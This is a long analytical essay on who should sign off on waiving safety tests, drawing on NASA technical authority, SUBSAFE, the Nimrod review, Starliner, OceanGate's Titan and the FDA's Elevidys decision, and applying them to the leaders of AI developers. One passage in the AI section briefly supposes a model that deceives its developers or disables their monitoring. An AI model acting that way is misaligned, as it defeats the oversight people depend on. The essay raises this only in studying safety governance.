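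NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the latest version of the agency's rules for spaceflight projects, keeps the technical authority but places it inside the existing departments. (A NASA software handbook lists its expiry date as August 2026, so a replacement is due.) The technical authority has three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Authority passes from the administrator through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer to named people at NASA's field centres, such as a project's chief engineer.

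NASA's technical authorities must be funded independently of the project, and managers at their own centre sign their performance appraisals. Most engineers on a project therefore don't qualify, including many of the people who know the hardware best. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a training presentation, explains that engineers funded by the project have technical competence and the influence that comes with it, but cannot hold the authority. They can analyse, advise and object, but someone whose salary doesn't come from the project has to sign off.

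NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, guidance on the same system, uses a pressure tank to show which requests need that signature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency standard requires the tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and the project sets its own requirement at 1.7 times. If the project later wants to return to 1.5, its own board can agree, because the project added the extra margin. If it wants 1.4, it needs a technical authority's approval. The principle is that whoever agreed to a requirement must agree to waive it. A project can therefore drop a test that it added itself, but not one that an agency standard requires.

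The request for 1.4 goes to the project's chief engineer, who isn't supposed to answer from personal opinion. The chief engineer passes it to the level of the organisation that set the standard, consults the lead specialist in the discipline, and makes sure the technical side has settled its disagreements before the project gets an answer. Some requests need approval from two branches, and others must be approved at a higher level. NASA's safety chief delegates most approvals to the safety authorities on projects but keeps a few subjects, including nuclear flight safety and orbital debris.

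The NASA handbook also describes what an engineering authority considers when a project asks to relax a software rule: the effects on health and safety, how critical the software is, and whether a later mission might reuse it. Ariane 5 failed because of guidance software inherited from Ariane 4, which shows why reuse matters. The handbook adds that such waivers are never permanent.

The present system differs from the Board's proposal in several ways.

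| | Columbia board's proposal | NASA's present rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may waive a technical standard | The authority alone | The authority, for agency and centre standards; the project has more say over requirements it set itself |
| Who accepts the residual risk | Not assigned separately | A manager, with the authority's concurrence |
| Where the money comes from | Directly from headquarters | Any source independent of the project |
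| Part in cost and schedule decisions | None | Helps the project balance them against safety |
| Who decides what counts as an anomaly | The authority | Not among the duties common to all authorities |

Asking a manager to accept the risk as well is probably an improvement, since engineers have sometimes been too ready to approve. Other changes weaken the authority's independence. The engineering authority on a project also leads its engineering work, and the project manager must agree to the appointment. The 2007 training material noted this problem and repeated a NASA principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Under the present rules, when a project wants relief from a technical requirement it derived itself, an independent specialist in the relevant technology must agree.

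In return, NASA gets authorities who sit on the project's boards and hear about problems early, whereas a specialist at headquarters might see only the papers the project team chose to send. Jensen and Meckling's trade-off applies here too, because moving the authority closer to the knowledge also moves it closer to the project's aims.

### Accepting the risk and objecting to it

A technical authority's approval is only one of the steps NASA requires. If a decision leaves a residual risk to safety or the mission, the responsible authorities must formally concur on the technical merits. If the risk is to people or expensive hardware, the safety organisation must also agree that it is acceptable. This gives specialists a say in the value judgement as well as the facts, and so goes further than the 2010 standard, which treats the safety official's signature as a finding that the request was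 within policy. If lives are at risk, the responsible manager must then formally accept the risk, and the people who will bear it must consent.

For a crewed flight, the astronauts or their official spokesperson must consent to the risk, and so must their chain of supervisors. According to an older NASA policy, supervisors must agree because someone who has volunteered may be reluctant to decline even an inappropriate risk. An astronaut who refuses a seat might reasonably worry about not being offered another.

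This works for a small crew who have trained on the vehicle and can question its engineers. It is much harder to apply to people living under the flight path, and in the invented pathogen case nearly everyone exposed would have no connection to the company. A developer could appoint a spokesperson for them, but the developer would then be choosing who consents on the public's behalf.

Anyone on a NASA team can also object to a decision. The rules let team members agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, along with each side's position, its consequences and its recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the same information orally and write it up later. Management must record its answer and give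 it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the NASA administrator.

Meanwhile the manager may go ahead "at risk", after informing the next level up. Under the rule, the two sides should settle the matter first whenever possible. The rule makes no exception for a waiver that an authority has refused, although such refusals are binding under the 2007 guidance. Going ahead is sensible if the step is reversible, such as cutting metal for a tank that may later have to be scrapped. An appeal cannot reverse a launch, but NASA has two other safeguards for that case. The heads of engineering, safety and health hold a review before a launch, where they formally concur or refuse. According to the 2007 training material, the safety chief can also suspend any operation in an extreme case.

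A dissent process helps only those willing to use it. During Columbia's last flight, the engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an objection but never sent it. According to the NASA training slides, a dissenter must personally decide that the decision should change for the good of the agency and that the issue is important enough to raise with higher management. An engineer who wants a test because the evidence is missing may find it hard to be that sure.

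### The submarine manager's list of options

The US Navy separates these roles more sharply. After the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let it surface in an emergency. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who led ship design and engineering at the Naval Sea Systems Command, described the programme to the House Science Committee in October 2003.

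A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and delivery. A technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs and repairs are technically acceptable. A safety office checks that the work and its records comply. The manager makes the final choice, but only among options the technical authority has found acceptable.

Suppose a shipyard wants to skip an inspection of a welded pipe because the submarine is due at sea. The technical authority might accept the inspection, a replacement pipe or a shallower diving limit until the next refit. The manager can then choose whichever of these suits the budget and schedule, but can't send the submarine to sail at full depth with an uninspected weld, even by offering to accept the risk.

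This resembles the economists' suggestion that a manager should commit to a limited set of choices, except that here the specialists draw up the list. The manager can choose from it without understanding the metallurgy, and the specialists don't need to know what a week's delay costs. But a technical authority that is too cautious might list only one option, which would in effect give it the final say, so the manager needs some way to ask another specialist whether the list is too short.

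SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, tests or inspections that someone else can verify. A welder's assurance that the joint is sound doesn't count. If a record is missing, the people who want to sail have to produce it. Challenger's engineers, by contrast, were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

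Sullivan reported that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it had lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had not certified the Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan told the committee that it had never lost a certified submarine. Less than two years after his testimony, the San Francisco, a certified submarine, ran into an undersea mountain. One sailor died, but the crew surfaced and got the vessel back to port.

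At the old rate, the Navy could have expected about 13 losses in those forty years. The chance of one or none would have been roughly 1 in 40,000, so luck alone doesn't explain the change. But the old rate includes primitive early boats and the accidents of two world wars. After the Second World War, the Navy lost three submarines in under 18 years, the last of them the Thresher. At that rate, the chance of one loss or none in forty years is a little under 1%. Even that rate is biased upwards, because the period ends with the sinking that led to the programme. Excluding the Thresher raises the chance to about 6%.

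The drop was probably real, but it is weak evidence about the effect of dividing the roles. The Navy introduced SUBSAFE along with better pipe joints, a faster way to blow water out of the ballast tanks, more audits and better training, while submarine design was improving anyway. It kept no comparable fleet under the old management, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

The record also leaves out failures that did not sink a submarine. The falsified steel tests caused no sinkings, but they went unnoticed for 32 years in a system that depends on test records.

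### Nimrod and the named commander

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the causes. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. Modifications over several decades had created this hazard.

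Britain's Ministry of Defence had paid BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, to compile a safety case between 2001 and 2005. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and this one should have identified the hazard. When BAE handed it over, more than 40% of the hazards in it were still "open" and more than 30% were "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that people throughout the project had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

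The ministry's project team had also hired the defence technology company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work, and sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the customer was to accept the work. QinetiQ then signed it off. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

QinetiQ was a separate company, but the project team was its customer, and NASA's rule about funding would have disqualified an adviser in that position. The rule wouldn't have ensured that anyone read the reports, though, and a signature on an unread report can be worse than none because other people rely on it. Suppose a project team working alone has a 40% chance of finding a serious error, but is less careful once an adviser is involved, so its chance falls to 20%. If the adviser doesn't read the report,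 the overall chance stays at 20%. If the adviser does read it and the two work independently, the adviser needs a 25% chance of finding the error just to bring the overall chance back to 40%.

The ministry set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010 and brought in a system of duty holders. A duty holder is a named officer in the chain of command who is personally responsible for the risk to life from a particular set of aircraft. The lowest-level duty holder may be the commander of an air base, the next is a more senior commander, and the highest is the head of the service. Each must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A duty holder who can't do that must stop the flying or take the problem to the next level. Certified engineers advise the duty holders, and another engineer, in the organisation that buys and supports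 the aircraft, is responsible for the safety of the design.

The British system therefore leaves risk acceptance with a manager, the duty holder, who commands the people who will be on the aircraft. That should make the officer take the risk more seriously than the head of product in the invented case, who may never meet anyone a pathogen would harm. This arrangement also answers one of Haddon-Cave's complaints, that responsibility for airworthiness had been spread so thinly that it was hard to say who held it.

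A duty holder still wants the mission to go ahead, and can ground an aircraft more easily than pay to redesign it. Officers also change posts every few years, so a commander may be tempted to leave a problem that is slow and expensive to fix to a successor. The British record, like the Navy's, can't show how well the design works, because fatal crashes are too rare and the fleet has changed too much since 2006.

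### Starliner

The best recent test of NASA's system of technical authorities is the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. As the capsule approached the station, propulsion failures temporarily left it without full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers recovered control and docked. NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned safely on another spacecraft more than eight months after launch.

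NASA published its 311-page inquiry into Starliner in February 2026. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, found failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the capsule's defects, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk. NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Aerospace America reported Isaacman's warning that such decision-making could create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight.

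When all this happened, the agency already had technical authorities with their own funding, three branches and a route for dissent. These arrangements did not stop the programme's goals from influencing its technical decisions.

Part of the explanation is that NASA's specialists had limited knowledge of Starliner. Boeing built the spacecraft under a fixed-price contract, and NASA supervised the work lightly. Isaacman said this left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft to certify it with confidence. According to Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, the inquiry named NASA's oversight model among the "critical vulnerabilities" the flight had revealed. Even with secure salaries and a veto, specialists can't object to a weakness they don't know about, as was the case for aviation regulators with MCAS.

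*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* also reports that Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said it had been unclear who had the authority to make decisions. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until it released the inquiry. One threshold for that category is $2 million in costs, and Isaacman said the flight had exceeded it about a hundredfold. He counted the delay in classifying it among the agency's mistakes. The Columbia board had wanted its technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, which is closely related to deciding how to classify a mishap.

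NASA did refuse to bring the astronauts home on Starliner, which it judged unsafe, although Boeing had expressed confidence in the capsule and the delay was long and embarrassing. The empty capsule then landed safely, but that doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. The decision shows that the agency could still refuse a flight once everyone had seen the thrusters fail. Refusing the launch in June would have been harder, because the evidence was thinner and the programme wanted to go ahead.

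NASA has since made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well (Isaacman, 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*). Under *NPR 7120.5F*, the associate administrator also decides whether programmes and the most important projects may proceed from one phase to the next. Unless NASA changes that rule, one official will hold both kinds of authority that the Columbia board wanted to separate.

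Isaacman argues that the change does the opposite. The divisions that run missions now report directly to him, which he says lets the associate administrator be as objective as possible, in line with the Columbia board's conclusions. His argument is fair if the power to approve programmes moves as well. But in the same message he asks the associate administrator to empower the technical authorities with "rigorous impatience" about the agency's goals, an odd instruction for someone who is meant to be independent of the schedule. The directors of the field centres, where most technical authorities work, also still report to the associate administrator.

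Isaacman also ordered a review of the technical authorities. The review must preserve their independence and consider adding a fourth branch to represent the people who operate spacecraft.

### Delay, blame and drift

Managers object that another signature takes time, and a single authority could certainly become a bottleneck. The Columbia board counted 3,233 waivers on the shuttle's list of critical items. If a specialist took a day to review each one, the 44 warrant holders would have needed about 73 working days each, or a third of a working year, for the shuttle alone. Overloaded specialists would probably start approving whatever the project sent them. NASA shortens the queue by delegating authority to people on each project, but they are somewhat less independent.

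For a single important decision, the delay is easier to justify. In the earlier test-value example, a three-week test cost $4 million. If delay accounted for all of that, a three-day review would cost about $570,000, and it would be worthwhile if it had better than about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing a $500 million loss. Much of the delay that people blame on reviewers comes from late requests. A request that arrives ten days before a launch will hold it up, however quickly the specialist reads the request.

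The second objection is that when several people sign, nobody feels responsible. The Nimrod case supports this, since BAE, the project team and QinetiQ could each assume that another had done the checking. But they were all vouching for more or less the same thing, that the safety case was satisfactory. Griffin's three certifications each required the signer to answer a different question, which makes it easier to find out afterwards who got it wrong. NASA's rules also make one person, the programme or project manager, ultimately responsible for safety and success, whatever the technical authorities do.

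Gradual drift toward the project's view is harder to prevent. An engineer who attends the project's weekly meetings shares the team's setbacks and deadlines, and may come to see a refusal as letting colleagues down. Paying the engineer from outside the project helps only a little.

The rules on funding can also weaken. A NASA (2018) council document on technical authority included a step to update the stated sources of funding "to match the existing practices". This may have been harmless tidying, but it could also have recorded a loss of independence that had already happened. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the safety advisory panel's 2025 report said that a technical authority needs assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources and continued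 support from leaders. The panel was worried about changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets, and NASA's announcement of the report named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

Funding from headquarters protects specialists only from pressure by people below headquarters. All three branches of NASA's system ultimately report to the administrator, who hears final appeals and has also promised the government a return to the Moon. A regulator outside the agency could be independent of those promises, but it would know less about the spacecraft.

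Below that level, an organisation can at least check whether its technical authorities are becoming lax. Projects draw attention to refused waivers by complaining, but approvals go unnoticed. A specialist who has approved every request for two years may be working with a careful project or may have stopped reading the requests. To find out which, someone from another branch would have to recheck the evidence for a sample of the approved requests.

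## Whether a technically competent executive changes the answer

A company may think it can do without a separate technical authority if the executive in charge understands the evidence. In the invented case, the chief technology officer could settle the dispute between the test lead and the head of product in an afternoon. The argument for leaving it to that executive has two premises and a conclusion:

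1. Managers override specialists because they don't understand the evidence.
2. A technically trained executive does understand it.
3. So a technically trained executive can safely hold the final sign-off.

The first premise, that managers override specialists out of ignorance, is not always true. Robert Lund agreed to launch Challenger after drawing up the charts against it. Ignorance surely causes some overrides, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that weaker premise, because a trained executive may still have whatever motive caused the others. The second premise, that a trained executive understands the hazard, is true only for some hazards, since nobody trains in everything that can go wrong with a product.

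### Knowledge and incentives, one at a time

The earlier test-value example can separate the two. Suppose a developer makes 100 releases, of which five have a 12% chance of a dangerous fault, 20 have a 4% chance and 75 have a 0.8% chance. The average is 2%, as before. The other figures stay the same, so a test is worth its cost to everyone taken together when the chance of a dangerous fault is above about 1.5%, but to a firm that bears a fifth of the loss only when it is above about 7.4%.

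A manager who counts only the firm's losses and can't tell the releases apart treats each one as a 2% risk and waives every test. If the same manager learns to tell them apart, with the same incentives, he or she requires tests for the five most dangerous releases but still waives them for the 20 in the middle.

If the manager's incentives change but their knowledge does not, they will count everyone's losses but still know only the 2% average. They will test all 100 releases, including the 75 for which the test costs more than it is worth.

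| Who signs | Releases tested | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, counts the firm's losses | 0 | $0 |
| Informed, counts the firm's losses | 5 | $158 million |
| Ignorant, counts everyone's losses | 100 | $151 million |
| Informed, counts everyone's losses | 25 | $308 million |

People who want a trained executive in charge are right that, given the same bonus, an executive who understands the evidence does much better than one who doesn't. The squared-error comparison gave the same ranking. But how much that knowledge helps depends on the incentives. If the signer counted only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 29%, and even an executive with perfect knowledge would waive all 100 tests.

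Counting everyone's losses also asks for more than independence does, since a specialist with no stake in the launch may still be overcautious.

The example assumes that training makes a person's estimates more accurate. Training in a neighbouring field may only make the person surer of them.

### OceanGate's Titan

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, was piloting it. Rush had a degree in aerospace engineering from Princeton and had worked as a flight-test engineer on fighter jets. Titan's passenger compartment was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Vessels that dive that deep normally have a spherical hull, which spreads the pressure evenly but holds about three people, and Rush wanted to carry five.

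According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate pressure-tested four one-third-scale models of the first hull in 2015 and 2016, and all four imploded. The strongest reached a pressure equivalent to a depth of about 4,300 metres, deeper than the Titanic (about 3,800 metres) but short of the company's target of 4,500. In several tests the end caps seem to have failed before the cylinder, so the company had some technical reason to carry on. The director of engineering proposed testing another model with titanium ends, at a cost of $100,000 to $150,000. OceanGate refused, although this was less than the $250,000 a passenger would later pay for one seat.

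The company also went without certification from a classification society, an independent body that checks the design and construction of vessels. In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate argued that certification could take years and did little about human error, and that bringing outsiders up to speed was "anathema" to rapid innovation. The complaint had some merit. One industry route for approving an unusual material involves repeatedly pressurising a full-size hull, and the number of dives then allowed is half the number of test cycles, minus 1,000. OceanGate would have needed more than 2,000 cycles to get approval for a single dive, which a small company might never have been able to afford. But OceanGate's own testing was very limited. It tested the second hull in a pressure chamber, but none of the 11 test dives before the first Titanic expedition went below 170 metres. There was good reason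 to have someone else check the design, since Rush himself once said that when you innovate, "it's really hard to tell how far outside the box you really are".

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was a submersible pilot and diver with more than 25 years' experience, though not an engineer. In January 2018 he inspected the first Titan, listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull. The BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said* quotes Rush's reply from the transcript of their meeting: "No-one is dying under my watch - period." OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December, before the agency began investigating.

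In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering, who had often been hostile to Lochridge's warnings, refused to approve Titanic dives himself because the hull seemed to flex too much and the monitoring system was raising alarms. His refusal makes it harder to defend Rush on the grounds that an engineer was better placed than a pilot to judge a hull. Rush scheduled more test dives, and during an inspection before one of them a pilot found a crack in the carbon fibre. OceanGate took that hull out of service. The director testified that his refusal had cost him his job.

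OceanGate built a second hull and relied on sensors to warn of damage. Rush had often said that if a hull went quiet and later grew noisy again, that would be ample warning. The second hull went quiet in 2021. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang near the end of a dive, and the strain readings changed afterwards. The hull was also noisier that year than in 2021, but Rush went on diving. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid the change in strain. A plot against depth would have revealed it. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2025), also criticised the company's analysis of these data. But the US Coast Guard judged that nobody needed much engineering expertise to see the rise in noise, because it was plain in the dive log.

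Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, risked his own life on Titan's final dive, which suggests that he thought the hull was sound. But he also had financial reasons to keep diving. He had advanced the company $1.85 million in the previous year, and it had already spent passengers' fees that it could not refund. The US Coast Guard blamed financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence for his decision to continue. Nobody can now say how much each contributed, so Titan isn't a clean test of the competence argument. It is still fairly good evidence that an executive with an engineering degree can make unsafe decisions even when he will be aboard the vessel himself.

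On paper, several people could have stopped the dives. The mission director had the power to cancel a dive, but reported to Rush. On a 2021 dive, Rush resisted repeated instructions to drop a tray of weights and surface, because the company had no spare tray. OceanGate's safety manual described a director of safety, but investigators couldn't identify anyone who held the post. The board met regularly but heard mostly what Rush chose to tell it. US regulators had little authority over an unregistered vessel that dived in international waters. The post of engineering director was empty by 2023, and the US Coast Guard concluded that Rush had left it empty so that nobody could block that year's expedition. The only refusal that had worked came in 2019, from an employee whom Rush could dismiss and didn't have to replace.

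### A physician overrules his reviewers

The dispute over the gene therapy Elevidys was about whether to approve it on contested evidence, not whether to waive a test. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, had run its trial, and people at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed about what the results meant. The case is still relevant because the official who overrode the specialists was technically trained and had no product to sell.

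Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys gradually lose the ability to walk and later to breathe. The FDA approved it in 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, extended approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. BioPharma Dive reported that three review teams and two senior officials had recommended rejection because the data were insufficient and conflicting. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes a clinical review in which the FDA describes the decision as "overriding" reviewers.

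The main trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. Its primary measure was a score for everyday movements such as standing and climbing. After a year the treated boys were ahead by 0.65 points, but a gap at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time if the drug did nothing, so the trial failed on its primary measure. Researchers choose a primary measure in advance because, among a dozen measures, one or two will often look good by luck.

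Marks, in *Center Director Decisional Memo*, accepted that the trial had failed on its primary measure and agreed with the reviewers about safety, but he disagreed with them about the rest of the evidence. The treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the others and covered ten metres 0.42 seconds faster. The FDA had approved Duchenne drugs on timed tasks like these before. Boys who made more of the shortened protein also tended to do better on two of the tasks, though those data came from only 17 boys. Marks also gave weight to the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives.

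Marks had a better case than the words "failed trial" suggest. His memo reports six measures of movement. Multiplying each p-value by six, a crude correction for testing six measures, gives about 1.5% for rising from the floor and 2.9% for the ten-metre test, both under the customary 5%. It is less clear that the gains were big enough to matter. Marks compared them with published estimates of the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, and the ten-metre result fell short. For rising from the floor, the improvement was almost certainly 0.04 rises per second, which is less than twice the threshold of 0.023, and the bottom of its uncertainty range (0.02 to 0.07) is below the threshold. The memo gives the improvement as 0.4, about 17 times the threshold, but that is far outside the memo's own range. The error appears three times, even though Marks is a physician with a doctorate and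 had read the whole file.

The evidence was thinnest for patients who could no longer walk, only eight of whom had received the drug in the study Marks relied on. For six of them, he compared changes in arm function with records of other patients, without a control group. Approval for this group was provisional and depended on the idea that more of the protein would probably help.

There were experts on both sides of this dispute. The cover page of *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024) lists one reviewer as a physician with a doctorate, the other as holding a doctorate, and the three supervisors who concurred as physicians. Marks had trained in blood diseases and cancer. KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta’s Duchenne Gene Therapy* cites a count by the medical news site STAT, according to which this was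 the third time a top FDA official had overruled staff in favour of a Sarepta drug for Duchenne. The first official to do so, Janet Woodcock in 2016, was also a physician.

In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys, and in June it announced a second such death. Neither patient could walk, and the company stopped supplying the drug to patients who couldn't. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments. The company first refused, then complied, and a week later the agency let it resume supplying patients who could walk. That November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who couldn't walk and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure, to the label. Marks had left the agency in the spring after an unrelated dispute with the health secretary over vaccines.

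The deaths don't prove that the reviewers had read the trial correctly, because they had questioned whether the drug worked and agreed with Marks about its safety. With only eight patients, a fatal complication that strikes one in a hundred would go unseen 92% of the time. But if the reviewers had prevailed, far fewer patients who couldn't walk would have taken the drug, so a sound objection about its effectiveness would have protected people from a danger that nobody had measured. Rejection could also have done harm, since boys' muscles were wasting in the meantime. If Elevidys does help those who can still walk, some of them would have lost abilities they could not get back.

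### Placing the cases

The table sorts some of these signers and advisers by whether they understood the hazard and whether they stood to gain from going ahead.

| | Independent of the project | Stood to gain from going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood the hazard** | Marks and his reviewers on Elevidys; NASA's technical authorities, on systems they know well | Lund on the O-rings; the chief technology officer, on the test's statistics |
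| **Lacked the knowledge or the facts** | US aviation regulators on the 737 MAX's flight-control software | The head of product; the chief technology officer, on virology; Rush, on carbon-fibre hulls |

Rush is hard to classify because his degree would group him with Lund, but studying aircraft hadn't taught him how carbon fibre behaves after repeated dives. The engineers who did understand parts of the problem had mostly left or lost their jobs. The chief technology officer appears twice because that role is similarly hard to classify.

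Hiring an executive with better technical training makes the person who signs the waiver more competent but no more independent. For independence, the company has to change who sets the signer's pay and who can dismiss the signer, and a chief executive can hardly arrange that for himself or herself.

Being in the top left cell doesn't guarantee the right answer either, since Marks and his reviewers were all in it and reached opposite conclusions. A rule that gives the decision to someone both competent and independent still has to specify who decides when two such people disagree.

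### Studies of expert leaders

Researchers have found that organisations led by experts tend to do well. In the best-known study of hospitals, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) took the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) from a 2009 magazine ranking and looked up whether each chief executive had trained as a doctor. Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale of quality. In cancer care, they averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for the others. Physicians ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's overall honour roll.

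That gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a single fact about one person. But the study covers a single point in time, and Goodall says clearly that it can't show that physicians make better leaders. The best hospitals may prefer to appoint doctors, or doctors may prefer to run the best hospitals. Her background figures make this plausible, since physicians led under 4% of American hospitals (235 of about 6,500) but 51 of the top 100 for cancer. These top hospitals do a lot of teaching and research, and would probably look for a doctor whatever their results. Hospital size made no difference to the finding, which also held when she used rank order instead of scores. Even so, in cancer care the chief executive's training accounted for only about 9% of the variation in quality.

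Patient safety made up just 5% of the score. Death rates and the hospital's reputation among doctors counted for much more, and doctors might think better of a hospital run by another doctor. The data don't record whether a chief executive ever let someone skip a safety check.

Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied bosses lower in the hierarchy in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017). They used surveys of about 35,000 employees in the United States and Britain, and measured a boss's competence by whether the boss could do the employee's job, whether the boss had worked up through the company, and how competent the employee thought the boss was. A boss's competence predicted employees' job satisfaction more strongly than anything else they examined, including pay. They also followed some workers over time and found that satisfaction rose when a worker in the same job came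 to have a more competent supervisor.

Following the same people over time addresses the concern that cheerful workers praise everybody, but it doesn't fully rule out the possibility that workers who start to enjoy their jobs then think better of their bosses. Job satisfaction is also very different from safety. Engineers might tell more to a boss who understands their work, in which case bad news would move up the hierarchy sooner. But OceanGate's chief executive could understand what his engineers told him, and he punished them for telling him.

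Neither study measures waivers of safety tests. Both support appointing people who know the business to run it, but an organization can do that and still give someone else the final sign-off on waivers.

### The people at the top of AI developers

Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have unusually technical leaders. These leaders' opinions on a waiver would carry weight whatever formal powers the written rules give them.

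| Executive | Position | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Doctorate in biophysics |
| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder of Anthropic, which made him responsible for its safety policy in 2024 | Doctorate in theoretical physics |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience; shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures |
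| Shane Legg | Co-founder, Google DeepMind | Doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Studied computer science, left without a degree |
| Jakub Pachocki | Became chief scientist of OpenAI in 2024 | Doctorate in computer science |

Most of them could follow a technical report on a model, and several have done research that made such models possible. But these companies test for hazards in several fields, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amodei did laboratory research on proteins and Hassabis won his prize for work on them, so either could probably spot a badly designed biology test, but neither is a virologist. None of the six made a career in computer security.

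An executive's technical training is most relevant when the danger is the model itself, for example a model that deceives its developers or disables their monitoring. Here an executive may know as much as the test lead, because the field is young and many of its specialists learned the same machine learning. But in such a young field, nobody has a long record of being right or wrong. An executive who feels sure that a new model won't deceive anyone has little evidence to check that judgement against, and a test lead who disagrees has not much more, whereas a virologist can draw on decades of laboratory work.

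All six are weaker on independence than on technical competence. Amodei and Kaplan are founders with shares in Anthropic. Altman received no stake when OpenAI restructured in 2025, but a chief executive responsible for growth has a reason to want a launch even without shares. All six would also be judging a product that they, or people they hired, had built.

### How confidence affects advice

A trained executive may discount specialists more readily than an untrained one. Kelly See and colleagues (2011), in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, found that people with more power were surer of their own judgements, took less advice and were less accurate. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people about financial terms, some of them invented. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance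 were more likely to claim that they recognised the invented ones. These studies mostly used short tasks with little at stake, and feeling knowledgeable isn't the same as having a doctorate. Still, they suggest that a chief technology officer who has read forty papers on biology models may miss the limits of their own knowledge, unlike a head of product who knows they don't understand virology.

Being right about a technical question can make this worse. In 2015, at a test dive of an earlier OceanGate submersible, staff noticed that a hatch latch had barely engaged. Rush, the pilot, was confident the hatch couldn't leak, and dived over their objections. The company's own review found that he was right about the hatch but still criticised the decision, and blamed a "get it done" mentality that came partly from having the chief executive as pilot and important guests watching. An executive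 who overrules a few objections and turns out to be right will naturally trust his judgement more the next time, and that objection may be about the hull.

An executive's technical training also changes how an override looks afterwards. If the head of product ships against the test lead's advice, anyone reading the file can see that a commercial manager overruled a scientist. But if the chief technology officer does it and writes two paragraphs on statistical power, it looks as if two scientists disagreed. That reasoning might be correct, or it might be influenced by a bonus, and the chief technology officer may not know which. Marks at least set out his reasons at length in a public document, so outsiders can check his arithmetic. A company that wants its executives to have this power could require them to publish their reasons in the same way, with the specialist's objection attached.

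### Weak arguments and spurious objections

The best argument for the competent executive is that specialists often need someone to challenge them. The chief technology officer, for example, could notice that a pathogen test that reassured the virologist had been badly prompted. Specialists may also object to a waiver for poor reasons, such as wanting a test out of habit or wanting one whose result couldn't change the decision. An untrained manager can't tell these requests from the serious ones, and so has to accept them all or guess which to refuse.

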